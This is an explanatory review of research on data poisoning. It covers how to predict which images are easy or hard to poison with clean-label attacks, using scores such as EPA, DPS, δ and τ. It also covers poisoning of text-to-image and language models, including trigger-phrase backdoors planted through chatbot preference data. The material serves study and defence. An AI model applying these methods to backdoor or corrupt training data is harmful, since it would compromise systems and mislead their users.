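*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) compared two ways to find fragile predictions, using logistic regression on five text-classification tasks. The first, which may be easier, was to look at the model's confidence. The second used influence estimates, the method behind Koh and Liang's attack, to search for a small set of training texts whose removal would flip each prediction.

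Less confident predictions tended to need fewer removals. But in many cases, such as the isolated frog, the model was confident and removing a small set was still enough. The smallest sets contained a single text. The model had wrongly classed one favourable film review as negative, and removing one hostile review, which also mentioned sex and drugs, corrected the error.

The search found a set for about 80% of the film reviews but for only 9–12% of the student essays. The average set size leaves out every prediction for which the search found nothing, so it is a poor measure of how hard a dataset is. With simple word counts as features, the average was 151 texts for film reviews and 134 for essays, which makes the essays look slightly easier even though the search failed on nearly nine in ten of them.

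Xu and colleagues found a sharper mismatch between final confidence and resistance to poisoning when they used gradient matching to make networks classify planes as birds. Clean models classified one set of planes correctly almost throughout training (a high EPA, the measure that the next section explains). Networks finished training with an average confidence of 99.85% in the correct label for these planes, and the attack succeeded 47% of the time. A second set had a lower EPA but a higher final confidence, 99.99%, and the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time.

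They had selected the second set to have a final confidence above 98%, so the test covers only a narrow range. Within that range, final confidence did not distinguish fragile predictions from robust ones. A confidence of 60% might still be a useful warning that a prediction is fragile.

### Targets from the same cluster

Neither removal nor relabelling is clean-label poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues come closer, because they ran gradient matching itself and changed only the choice of targets. Each attack aimed at 30 CIFAR-10 images of one class at once. In 24 attacks, the images came from a single cluster, found by grouping images according to a clean network's internal features. In another 24, they were drawn at random from the class. Every attack had a 1% poison budget and a perturbation bound of 16, and its results were averaged over eight trained models.

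| Attacks included | Targets misclassified, random choice | Targets misclassified, one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful attack | 30.0% | 95.1% |
| Five most successful | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| Ten most successful | 11.4% | 26.4% |
| All 24 | 7.2% | 13.4% |

Choosing a cluster of targets nearly doubled the average success rate. But the table implies that the 14 least successful attacks averaged about 4% however the researchers chose their targets. The whole advantage came from a minority of clusters, including one where the attack flipped almost every target, while it flipped very few in most clusters.

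The advantage probably arises because similar images produce similar gradients, so one set of poisons can match all 30 at once. The gradients of random images point in different directions, and poisons that match their sum may match none of them well. Every attack had 30 targets, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about attacks on a single target.

### Four causes of difficulty

**Thin support in the training data** makes a prediction fragile. Researchers have shown this directly for removal and mislabelling by changing the data and retraining, but for clean-label poisoning it is an inference. Removing images takes away evidence for the correct label, while poisoning leaves that evidence in place and adds evidence for another label. A target could depend on 30 training images, and gradient matching could still fail if the attacker can't make poisons that affect that target. A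 direct test would measure data support and attack success rate on the same images.

**Closeness to a particular wrong class** has mixed support. Experiments show that the choice of poison class affects success, but the claim that closeness explains this is partly inference. In the transfer-learning experiments of Xu and colleagues, the clean model's confidence in the poison class averaged 14.2% when feature-collision attacks succeeded and 1.2% when they failed. For bullseye polytope attacks, the averages were 4.3% and 0.1%. But success could also depend on the poison class because some classes make poor poisons against any target, as Huang and colleagues found with trucks.

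**How well poisons can imitate the target's gradient** corresponds to $w$ in the vote. For some targets, there may be no permitted alteration that brings the poisons' gradient close to the direction of the target's. This is an inference from how the attack works, and the cluster experiment is consistent with it.

Xu and colleagues also raised the poison budget for ten of the hardest targets. Success was 63.8% with a 1% budget and 72.5% with a 5% budget, which matches 51 and 58 successes in 80 trials, a difference that chance could produce. If every poison had the same effect, five times as many should have made the attack succeed far more often on most of these targets. Perhaps the extra poisons pushed the model in a direction that did little to flip the target. Comparing the final gradient similarity for each target-class pair with the pair's ASR would test this, but Xu and colleagues did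 not do so.

**Training randomness** changes outcomes from trial to trial, but it can't explain why some pairs consistently succeed more often than others. If all 900 pairs in the plane experiment had shared the average success rate, only about 136 would have succeeded in all eight trials, but 528 did.

Randomness blurs the line between targets that flip and targets that don't. Suppose it shifts the lead in the frog example up or down with a standard deviation of 3, and the attacker adds ten poisons of weight 1. The contested frog, now 7 behind on average, flips in about 99% of trials. The typical frog, still 18 ahead, practically never does. Only a frog with an original lead of about 10 flips in some trials but not others. If real leads vary much more than the noise does, most pairs will succeed almost always or almost never, and few will have a success rate near the average.

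## Can easy and hard targets be identified without running an attack?

The surest way to find out whether a target is vulnerable is to attack it, but this takes a lot of computing. Xu and colleagues needed 72 training runs per image when they trained from scratch, and each run took up to an hour and 40 minutes. They therefore proposed four scores that can be computed using only clean models. EPA and DPS rate the target image as a whole, while the poisoning distance δ and the budget bound τ rate a target together with a poison class.

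### Scores from clean training

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) rests on a simple idea: if networks classify an image correctly from early in training and rarely waver, a few poisons are unlikely to change the result. To compute it, train $M$ clean networks from different random starting points for $N$ epochs each, and record the label that each network gives the target after every epoch. EPA is the share of those labels that are correct:

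$$
\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}
$$

Here $f_{m,n}(x_t)$ is the label that network $m$ predicts after epoch $n$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks for 40 epochs, so each image's EPA summarises 4,000 predictions. For transfer learning, they averaged the networks' confidence in the correct label instead of counting correct predictions.

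EPA requires the correct label, which a defender may not have. The dominant prediction score (DPS) uses the most frequent label instead:

$$
\mathrm{DPS}=\max_{y}\;\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y\}
$$

Suppose three clean networks, trained for four epochs each, label one image as follows:

| Network | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
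| 1 | deer | frog | frog | frog |
| 2 | cat | frog | cat | frog |
| 3 | frog | frog | frog | frog |

Nine of the 12 labels are "frog". If the image shows a frog, its EPA is 9/12 = 0.75, and so is its DPS. If it shows a cat, its EPA is 2/12, or about 0.17, but its DPS is still 0.75. All three networks predict "frog" at the final epoch, so those predictions alone would not show that some earlier labels were different.

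The two scores are identical whenever the most frequent label is correct. Xu and colleagues ranked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by DPS and counted how often this was so. Their cumulative counts give these shares for each fifth of the ranking:

| Images ranked by DPS | Most frequent label is correct |
|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 99.6% |
| Second fifth | 96.8% |
| Third fifth | 88.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 70.4% |
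| Lowest fifth | 45.6% |

DPS is therefore a good substitute for EPA among the images with the steadiest predictions. A low DPS also guarantees a low EPA, because EPA never exceeds DPS. Images that clean networks consistently misclassify count as easy to poison under EPA but hard under DPS. Which measure is right probably depends on the poison class. An attacker who wants the label that the networks already give does not need to poison anything, but one who wants a third label may find the image as hard to poison as a correctly classified one.

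### Scores for a target and a poison class

An image has only one EPA, so EPA can't show which wrong label would be easiest to produce. The poisoning distance δ can. It starts from a clean model with parameters $\theta_c$ and measures how large a step would make that model give the target the poison class:

$$
\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\;f(x_t;\theta_c-\eta\,g_t)=y_p\},\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_p;\theta_c)
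$$

The direction $g_t$ is the gradient of the mislabelled target, which gradient matching tries to imitate. So δ measures how hard the attacker would have to push the model if the poisons imitated that gradient perfectly. It doesn't measure how well they can imitate it, which is a separate possible cause of difficulty discussed in the previous section.

Xu and colleagues find δ by binary search. They first try a step of 1, and double it until the model gives the poison class. They then halve the interval between the largest step known to fail and the smallest known to work, until it is no wider than 0.0001. If the model flips at any step of 0.11 or more, the search goes like this:

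| Step tried | Poison class? | δ lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | yes | 0 and 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | no | 0.0625 and 0.125 |
| 0.09375 | no | 0.09375 and 0.125 |

Nine more iterations bring the interval below 0.0001. The search assumes that once a step is large enough to flip the target, every larger step flips it too, but this need not hold for a neural network. If steps around 0.2 flipped the target but a step of 0.5 produced a third label, the search would look only above 0.5 and return too large a value.

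Despite its name, δ is a step size and not a distance. The distance that the parameters move is

$$
\|\theta_p-\theta_c\|=\delta\,\|g_t\|
$$

where $\theta_p$ are the parameters after the step. Suppose one target has a δ of 0.12 and a gradient of length 5, and another has a δ of 0.10 and a gradient of length 8. The first has the larger δ, but its model moves 0.6 while the other moves 0.8. Xu and colleagues justify the score by arguing that targets should be harder to poison if the model has to move further, yet δ and the distance can rank targets differently. Nor is $\theta_p$ necessarily the nearest model that flips the target, since the search looks in only one direction.

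The budget bound τ starts from the same altered model and estimates how many poisons it would take to make training produce it. The theory comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Training can settle at the altered model only if the gradients of the clean data and the poisons cancel there:

$$
G+\varepsilon\,G_P=0
$$

$G$ is the average gradient of the clean data with respect to $W$, the weights of the network's last layer, and $G_P$ is the average gradient of the poisons. In this formula, ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples, which is almost the same as the poison budget when both are small. Taking the inner product with $W$ gives $\langle W,G\rangle=-\varepsilon\,\langle W,G_P\rangle$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Lu and colleagues proved that $\langle W,G_P\rangle$ can't fall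 below a fixed value $-k_c$, whatever the poisons look like and however the attacker labels them. The budget must therefore satisfy

$$
\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle W,G\rangle}{k_c},\,0\right\},\qquad k_c\,e^{k_c}=\frac{c-1}{e}
$$

where $c$ is the number of classes. The constant $k_c$, a value of what mathematicians call Lambert's W function, is about 0.28 for two classes, 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for 200.

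The numerator is the rate at which the loss on the clean data rises as the last-layer weights grow by the same factor. It tends to be large when the altered model is confidently wrong about many clean images, so τ roughly measures the collateral damage that protects targets in linear models.

But τ is a lower limit on the number of poisons needed to reach one particular altered model, and many other models would also give the target the poison class. The attacker needs to reach only one of them, and some may take far fewer poisons. An experiment by Lu and colleagues on overall accuracy shows how much this can matter. They took an altered CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy 21.69 points below normal and calculated that reaching it would take 1.29 poisons per clean image. With 0.03 poisons per clean image, their attack didn't reach that network but still lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, which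 is nearly two-thirds of the damage with less than a fortieth of the poisons.

Even for the chosen model, if it is a neural network, a budget above τ is necessary but not sufficient for the attack to succeed. The condition also allows poisons that a clean-label attacker with a perturbation bound could never use. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Xu and colleagues, the average τ for the hardest and easiest poison classes ran from 0.04% to 0.34%. These values were all well below the attacker's 1% budget, even for combinations of classes where over 40% of trials failed. So τ may help to rank targets, but it didn't predict these failures.

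The class-specific scores take much less computation than EPA for a few images. On CIFAR-10, computing all nine values of δ for one image and one clean model takes 1.3 seconds, and computing all nine values of τ takes about 30 seconds. EPA requires 100 training runs, but those runs cover the entire test set.

### Images with the highest and lowest EPA

Xu and colleagues tested EPA mainly through the 72,000-trial experiment described earlier, which compared the 50 highest-EPA and 50 lowest-EPA images in each CIFAR-10 class. For planes, the average ASR was 47.28% in the high-EPA group and 93.83% in the low-EPA group. The high-EPA group was harder to poison in every class, though the difference was small for cats and dogs. Clean models are also least accurate on these two classes, at 82.66% for cats and 85.73% for dogs.

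The three car photographs described earlier fit the same trend. Out of 4,000 predictions for each car, clean models got 3,995 right for the most resistant, 2,710 for the next and 110 for the most vulnerable. Part of the last car's apparent vulnerability therefore existed before the attack, and the same must be true of other images in the low-EPA groups.

The transfer-learning experiment largely avoids this problem. The victim kept a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and fitted a new final layer to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Xu and colleagues again picked the images with the highest and lowest EPA, but only from those that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training.

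| Attack | Average ASR, high EPA | Average ASR, low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

The targets of successful feature-collision attacks had an average EPA of 0.41, compared with 0.73 for failed attacks. For bullseye polytope, the averages were 0.59 and 0.91. These differences are the best evidence that EPA measures more than whether a clean model is already wrong. But the ranges overlap, so no single cut-off separates successes from failures.

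Xu and colleagues also attacked a different network, VGG-13, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and this time they included images with a middling EPA. Each group appears to have had only four images, because the published rates are all whole numbers of successes out of 32, or eight trials per image. The averages over the two poison classes they tried are:

| EPA group | Gradient matching | Bullseye polytope |
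|---|---|---|
| Highest | 16% | 0% |
| Middle | 88% | 2% |
| Lowest | 100% | 67% |

Gradient matching, the stronger attack, had trouble only with the highest EPA group, whereas bullseye polytope had much success only against the lowest. With so few images the exact rates are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that EPA may separate easy targets from hard ones well at one end of its range and hardly at all over the rest, and that which end depends on the attack.

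The two sets of planes in the previous section, which could not be told apart by final confidence, fit this pattern. The harder set had an average EPA of 0.996, only slightly higher than the easier set's 0.925. The easier set was almost as easy to poison as the lowest-EPA planes in the main experiment, even though clean networks classified its images correctly about 92% of the time.

### Randomly chosen targets

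All of these tests compare groups that the researchers picked for their EPA. The main experiment used 100 of the 1,000 test images in each class, the top 5% and the bottom 5%, and left out the 90% in between. To see how EPA does on ordinary targets, Xu and colleagues drew 200 planes at random and calculated the correlation between each score and the ASR:

| Attack | EPA | DPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | −0.144 | −0.095 |
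| Bullseye polytope | −0.511 | −0.390 |

The correlations are negative, as expected, since a higher score should go with a lower ASR. But at a correlation of −0.144, a linear fit on EPA accounts for only 2% of the variance in success, compared with 26% for bullseye polytope. With 200 targets, the 95% confidence interval for −0.144 runs from about −0.28 to −0.01, and the interval for the DPS figure of −0.095 includes zero.

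Xu and colleagues take the consistent negative signs to confirm that DPS is a reliable substitute for EPA. The figures for gradient matching don't support that, because EPA itself barely predicts success there. They also seem to conflict with the 2025 version of the paper, where Xu and colleagues wrote that all their proposed factors "strongly correlate with real-world attack performance".

EPA separates two groups of planes by 47 points of ASR, yet its correlation with ASR is only −0.144. A straight-line relationship can't explain both figures. If EPA and ASR both followed bell curves, that correlation would put the average ASRs of the top and bottom 5% by EPA only about 0.6 standard deviations apart, or 18 points if the ASRs had a standard deviation of 30.

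The two results fit together if the relationship is strong at the extremes and weak in between. Here is an invented sample of 200 planes:

| Group | Planes | EPA | Average ASR | Standard deviation of ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 10 | 0.20 | 94% | 18 points |
| Middle 90% | 180 | 0.88 | 80% | 30 points |
| Highest 5% | 10 | 0.99 | 47% | 38 points |

The extreme groups are 47 points apart, as in the real experiment. Within each group, EPA is unrelated to success. The correlation over all 200 planes is −0.15, almost exactly what Xu and colleagues measured. It is weak because the 180 planes in the middle differ widely in ASR for reasons unrelated to EPA, and the 20 at the extremes are too few to make the overall correlation strong.

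The same arithmetic might explain why bullseye polytope has the stronger correlation. If its average ASRs were like those in the VGG-13 experiment (67%, 2% and 0%), with standard deviations of 40, 4 and 0 points, the correlation would be about −0.8. An attack that succeeds only against the lowest-EPA images produces a strong correlation because those images lie far from the others on the EPA scale.

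If the real data look like this, EPA is useful for picking out a few unusually resistant or vulnerable images but of little use for ranking the rest. A plot of the 200 planes would show whether this is the case, but Xu and colleagues published only the correlations.

### Different poison budgets

Whether EPA can separate easy targets from hard ones also depends on how many poisons the attacker has. At a 1% budget, gradient matching succeeds against nearly all dog images, which leaves almost no difference in outcomes for EPA to predict. Xu and colleagues therefore lowered the budget for a small set of dog images. In a second experiment, they raised the budget for the ten highest-EPA images they had selected from CIFAR-10 and lowered it for the ten lowest-EPA images.

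| Poison budget | Dogs, high EPA | Dogs, low EPA | Ten highest-EPA images | Ten lowest-EPA images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% | – | 70.0% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% | – | 97.5% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% | – | 97.5% |
| 0.75% | 96.3% | 100% | – | 95.0% |
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| 1.5% | – | – | 70.0% | – |
| 2% | – | – | 77.5% | – |
| 3% | – | – | 71.3% | – |
| 5% | – | – | 72.5% | – |

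For dogs, the gap between the groups was 2.5 points at a 1% budget and 40 points at 0.1%. Testing only at the usual 1% budget would have hidden most of the difference in difficulty among dogs.

In the last two columns, 50 poisons succeeded against the easiest images about as often (70%) as 2,500 did against the hardest (72.5%). Using 2,500 poisons, a 5% budget, meant altering half of the poison class, because CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

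Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is largely intrinsic to the target and that a larger budget can't fully make up for it. The results for gradient matching in this range support that conclusion. Success against the ten hardest images stayed between 70% and 78% at budgets of 1.5% and above, with no clear trend. But each rate comes from about 80 trials on ten images, and all of them use one attack. Finding good poisons with this attack may get harder as the number of images to alter grows, and a different attack might make better use of 2,500 poisons.

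### The TinyImageNet results

TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. In the 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues attacked the four highest-EPA and four lowest-EPA images of one TinyImageNet class with a 0.05% budget (50 poisons), and reported that EPA predicted difficulty on this dataset too. In the 2026 version, they report new results for the same class, poison classes, attacks and budget, and these mostly show the opposite pattern.

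| Attack and poison class | 2025: high EPA | 2025: low EPA | 2026: high EPA | 2026: middle EPA | 2026: low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, class 1 | 18.8% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 84.4% | 25.0% |
| Bullseye polytope, class 1 | 3.1% | 78.1% | 71.9% | 62.5% | 34.4% |
| Gradient matching, class 2 | 53.1% | 100% | 78.1% | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Bullseye polytope, class 2 | 34.4% | 78.1% | 59.4% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

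Low-EPA images were easier to poison in all four comparisons in the 2025 version, but harder in three of the four in the 2026 version. Averaged over the four comparisons, the attack success rate rose from 27% to 69% for high-EPA images and fell from 84% to 47% for low-EPA images.

Xu and colleagues now say that EPA doesn't consistently predict difficulty on this dataset. They suspect underfitting, because with only 500 images per class the networks' predictions fluctuate too much during training to be informative. They also computed EPA from only eight clean networks here instead of 100. Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for the reversal, because the 2025 experiment used the same dataset, type of network and number of clean runs.

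The rates again match four images per group, which is too few to show whether EPA works on TinyImageNet. Both the 2025 success and the 2026 failure could have been luck, so for now the evidence for EPA comes only from CIFAR-10. Repeating the test with 50 images per group from several classes, as on CIFAR-10, would show whether EPA works on TinyImageNet too.

### How well δ and τ predict the easiest poison class

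For each true class in the 72,000-trial experiment, Xu and colleagues compared the average δ and τ of the hardest poison class with those of the easiest. If the scores predict difficulty, both should be larger for the hardest class.

| True class | δ, hardest / easiest | τ in %, hardest / easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.119 / 0.105 | 0.237 / 0.190 |
| Car | 0.124 / 0.112 | 0.171 / 0.097 |
| Bird | 0.114 / 0.097 | 0.237 / 0.140 |
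| Cat | 0.093 / 0.095 (wrong) | 0.049 / 0.043 |
| Deer | 0.123 / 0.092 | 0.221 / 0.117 |
| Dog | 0.115 / 0.102 | 0.095 / 0.246 (wrong) |
| Frog | 0.137 / 0.112 | 0.197 / 0.158 |
| Horse | 0.106 / 0.137 (wrong) | 0.081 / 0.123 (wrong) |
| Ship | 0.119 / 0.085 | 0.336 / 0.232 |
| Truck | 0.125 / 0.106 | 0.130 / 0.058 |

Each score gets eight of the ten classes right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the scores carry some information.

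Xu and colleagues attribute the anomalies for cats and dogs to the small differences in ASR, only seven points in each case. That doesn't explain the anomaly for horses, where the hardest and easiest poison classes are 18 points apart, more than for planes, and both scores clearly rank the two classes in the wrong order.

The scores would also be less decisive for a single image than the averages make them look. For planes, δ averages 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.042 for the hardest poison class, and 0.105 with a standard deviation of 0.030 for the easiest. If the values followed bell curves, a randomly chosen pair from the hardest class would have a larger δ than one from the easiest class only about 61% of the time. For ships, where δ does best, the figure would be about 76%. τ is even noisier, with standard deviations usually larger than its averages.

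Xu and colleagues also compared poison classes within the same image, which is closer to what a defender would want to know. For every pair of classes, they compared the difference in ASR with the difference in δ. On average, the class with the higher ASR had the smaller δ, and the difference in δ grew with the difference in ASR. But their plot averages all comparisons with the same difference in ASR, which reduces some 36,000 comparisons to nine points. The average differences in δ are no larger than about 0.02, while δ typically varies by 0.03 to 0.05 among images with the same classes. Even if the trend is real, it may therefore be of little help with any one image. The paper doesn't report how often the class with the smaller δ had the higher ASR, which would show this directly.

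Xu and colleagues divided the high-EPA and low-EPA groups into ten tiers each, separately by EPA, δ and τ. In both groups, the average ASR varied more across tiers of δ or τ than across tiers of EPA. This supports their suggestion to use EPA for a coarse ranking and δ and τ for a finer one.

They leave out an obvious alternative, though, which is how often the networks from the clean runs that produce EPA give the target each wrong label. In the frog example above, "cat" came up twice, "deer" once and "truck" never, which suggests that "cat" would be the easiest poison class. This score takes no extra computation once the runs exist, so for anyone who already has those runs, δ and τ are worth computing only if they predict better. The transfer-learning results give some reason to expect the score to work, since clean models' confidence in the poison class was higher when attacks succeeded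 than when they failed.

### Other measures of difficulty

As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated these tests. Several other measures could compete with EPA, but most were designed for other purposes, and there are no direct comparisons on clean-label attacks.

The measure most similar to EPA is variance of gradients (VoG). Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) introduced it in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* to find images that people should check by hand. At several points in training, they calculate how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for the image's class. They then measure how much each pixel's effect varies between those points, average this over the image, and compare the result with other images of the same class. A high VoG means that the network keeps changing which parts of the image it relies on.

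VoG has practical advantages over EPA. Agarwal and colleagues found that three saved copies of one network ranked examples almost the same way as the full set of copies, and that the network's predicted label could replace the true one. Examples with higher VoG were misclassified more often, and this trend was clearer on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so VoG is worth trying on datasets like TinyImageNet, where EPA has trouble.

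They also found that images with a high VoG had lower error rates than the rest in the first three epochs of training, but higher error rates in the last three. EPA gives every epoch the same weight, so leaving some out might improve it. Xu and colleagues mention VoG as a possible alternative for future work but do not test it.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect that test examples which take more data to learn are harder to protect from poisoning. Suppose the best possible learning method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a test example reliably. The conjecture is that no defence can protect that test example against more than roughly $N/n$ poisons in a training set of $N$ examples. With 50,000 training images, the limit would be about 1,000 poisons for an image that takes 50 examples to learn and about 10 for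 one that takes 5,000.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for some simplified tasks. In one, there are $m$ possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of $m$ random examples before it is likely to have seen the test input. A training set of $N$ examples contains about $N/m$ copies of that input, and an attacker who tampers with those copies leaves the learner with no information about the input's correct label.

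The conjecture agrees with EPA in direction, since it implies that images that take more data to learn should be easier to poison. It also suggests a test: training clean networks on subsets of increasing size and recording when each image is first classified reliably. But the conjecture assumes an attacker who can insert and remove any examples, and a defender with the best possible learning method. Real clean-label attacks on ordinary networks may rank images differently.

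Data support can also be measured without an attack. *Datamodels* measures it as the number of training images that must be removed to flip a prediction. Researchers still use similar removal tests, mainly to compare methods for tracing predictions back to training data. For example, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) includes one on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images.

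Some CIFAR-10 images may be so resistant because the training set contains near-duplicates of them. *Datamodels* reports that for about 10% of the test images, a majority of the people who checked them judged that a training image showed the same scene. Many of these are near-duplicates. A network trained on an almost identical, correctly labeled photograph should classify the test image correctly from early on and be hard to mislead about it. If most of the highest-EPA images are of this kind, their resistance is partly a quirk of the dataset, and targets that hard may be rarer in practice. It would be easy to check how many of the highest-EPA images are among the test images with such matches.

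Another approach computes limits that, unlike τ, hold for every possible altered model. For linear classifiers and attacks that change labels, Gupta and colleagues proved that finding the exact number of changes needed to misclassify a given test point is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They therefore calculate a lower limit by splitting the training set into small parts, finding the fewest label changes each part would need on its own, and adding these up. Any linear classifier that gives the test point the wrong label must disagree with at least that many training labels.

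On the census dataset with 80,136 training points, this lower limit was above 500 for 5% of test points and above zero for 15%. The median was zero, which gives no protection. The average lower limit was 87 changes and the average upper limit was 2,542, so the true number is very uncertain for most points.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers attackers who alter features as well as labels, or who replace training examples outright. It assumes that poisoning does not change the order of the training data, so each certificate applies to one order. An ASR for training from scratch, by contrast, averages over trials with different orders.

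## Does success also vary by target in language and image-generating models?

Success seems to differ between targets in generative models too, but the evidence is much weaker than for image classifiers. Many results are averages, and the studies that separate targets often cover only a few targets or train only one model per target. These models produce images and text instead of labels, so studies also differ in what they treat as the target.

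### Copying a style

Xu and colleagues tested a few cases on latent diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The attacker wants the model to learn the style of a copyrighted image that is not openly in the training data. To do this, the attacker turns another picture, the base image, into a disguised training image that carries the style.

In the main example, the copyrighted image was a view of Tübingen in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the base image was the same view in watercolour. The more Xu and colleagues blurred the base image before making the disguise, the more the style faded from the generated images, and with heavy blurring the model learned nothing useful. They then tried a different copyrighted image in the same style but with a much simpler layout, and the model failed to pick up the style.

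Only the second test changed the target. The first blurred the base image, which the attacker uses to make the poison, so it affected the quality of the attack. The second test compares one success with one failure, and the two copyrighted images differ in more than their layout. Xu and colleagues give no success rates or repeated runs for either test, so the tests illustrate that difficulty can vary but don't measure how much or how often.

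### Concepts in text-to-image models

*Nightshade* (2023) covers many more targets. Each target is a concept, such as "dog", and the attacker wants prompts for it to produce something else, such as a cat. The researchers attacked 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They usually generated 1,000 images of a concept from the poisoned model and used a classifier to count how many failed to show it. Any wrong content counts as a success for the attacker, a looser standard than the ASR used for classifiers. Clean models fail to show the concept less than 8% of the time.

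The main results are averages over concepts. In a model trained from scratch on a million captioned images, a simple attack with mismatched captions succeeded 77% of the time with 500 poisoned samples and 92% with 1,000. But styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture while an object fills only part of it. Among 15 objects, the attack worked better on those that were rarer in the training data. This link was strong when the researchers counted all the data related to an object's meaning, but weak when they counted only uses of the word.

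They also tested this explanation with a stronger attack that alters images slightly and keeps their captions accurate. As they added clean images related to a concept, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose linearly, averaging about 2% of the number of related clean images. This is more direct evidence for data support than researchers have for clean-label attacks on classifiers, because the experiment varied the amount of clean data and measured the effect on the attack.

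However, the 2% figure doesn't apply to pretrained models. Three such models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 images, so 2% would be nearly 20,000 poisons. When the researchers trained these models further on 100,000 new images, 200 poisons were enough for success rates of 87–91%. The number of poisons needed may depend much more on clean images from the latest round of training than on those from earlier rounds.

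The 1,000 images per concept come from one poisoned model, so they show how consistently that model fails, but not whether the attack would work again after retraining. Training each model from scratch took eight days. The researchers also picked the replacement concept at random, so a concept that seems resistant may resist only that replacement.

### Names and qualities in chatbot answers

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives results by target for 22 language models. The researchers poisoned preference data, the pairs of answers, with the better one labelled, that developers use to shape a chatbot's behaviour. In their first experiment, the attacker alters 3% of this data so that the model mentions a chosen name or topic whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Success is the percentage-point increase, compared with a clean model, in the share of answers that mention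 the name or topic.

The averages and counts in this table are calculated from their results for each model:

| Name or topic | Average success | Range across models | Models where it was easiest | Models where it was hardest | Mentions by a clean model in 8,552 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 16 | 0.4 to 77 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Trump | 31 | 1 to 96 | 7 | 4 | 29 |
| Starbucks | 34 | 0.4 to 98 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
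| Immigration | 35 | 0.1 to 82 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Success can vary widely between targets within a single model. On Llama-2-7b, it was 4 points for Tesla and 96 for Trump, with an average of 67 over all four targets. But the order of difficulty changes from model to model. Tesla was the hardest target on average but the easiest on two models.

Fu and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how often a clean model already mentions the name, but the averages don't show a simple relationship. Clean models mentioned Starbucks least and Trump most, and the attack succeeded about equally often with both.

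Another experiment by Fu and colleagues makes it doubtful that Tesla is a hard target. They kept Tesla as the name and changed only the trigger, and success on Llama-3-8b ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers. Poisoning an earlier stage of training also removed most of the differences between names on this model. Success had ranged from 6 points for Tesla to 86 for Trump, but with the earlier poisoning it was between 89 and 99 for all four names. Koh and Liang's dog and fish images likewise looked almost equally vulnerable once the attack was strong enough.

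In a second experiment, the attacker tries to make answers worse in one respect when the trigger is present. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, and honesty scores by 0.2 to 12. Honesty fell least in all 22 models, a far more consistent pattern than for the names. But the scores come from an automatic grader with a separate scale for each quality, so honesty may be harder to damage or the grader may be less sensitive to it. Fu and colleagues do not report repeating the training in either experiment, so chance in training could account for some of the differences.

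In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied attacks without a trigger. The target is a type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the attacker wants the answers to include certain content, such as a particular year or any Central American country. Their main comparison keeps the poem task fixed and varies the content, which corresponds to the poison class. It covers 12 models and 16 combinations of content and poisoning method, each with ten poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones.

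The success rate averaged 38.8% over all models and combinations, but each model's highest rate was between 57% and 91.5%. Mentioning the content five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled success. The best method also depended on whether the content was a year or a person's name. Teaching the model to use any year from a set worked better than teaching it one fixed year, while for names, teaching it one fixed name worked much better. Sun and colleagues generated answers three times for each combination, so their results capture random variation in generation but not in training.

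### False facts

Attacks on facts are closer to the classifier setting, because the target is a question and the poison class is one particular false answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible falsehood and continued training language models on texts about them. The models gave the false answer 27–33% of the time when half of the texts were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were false. The training texts covered only these facts, so these doses are far above a normal poison budget.

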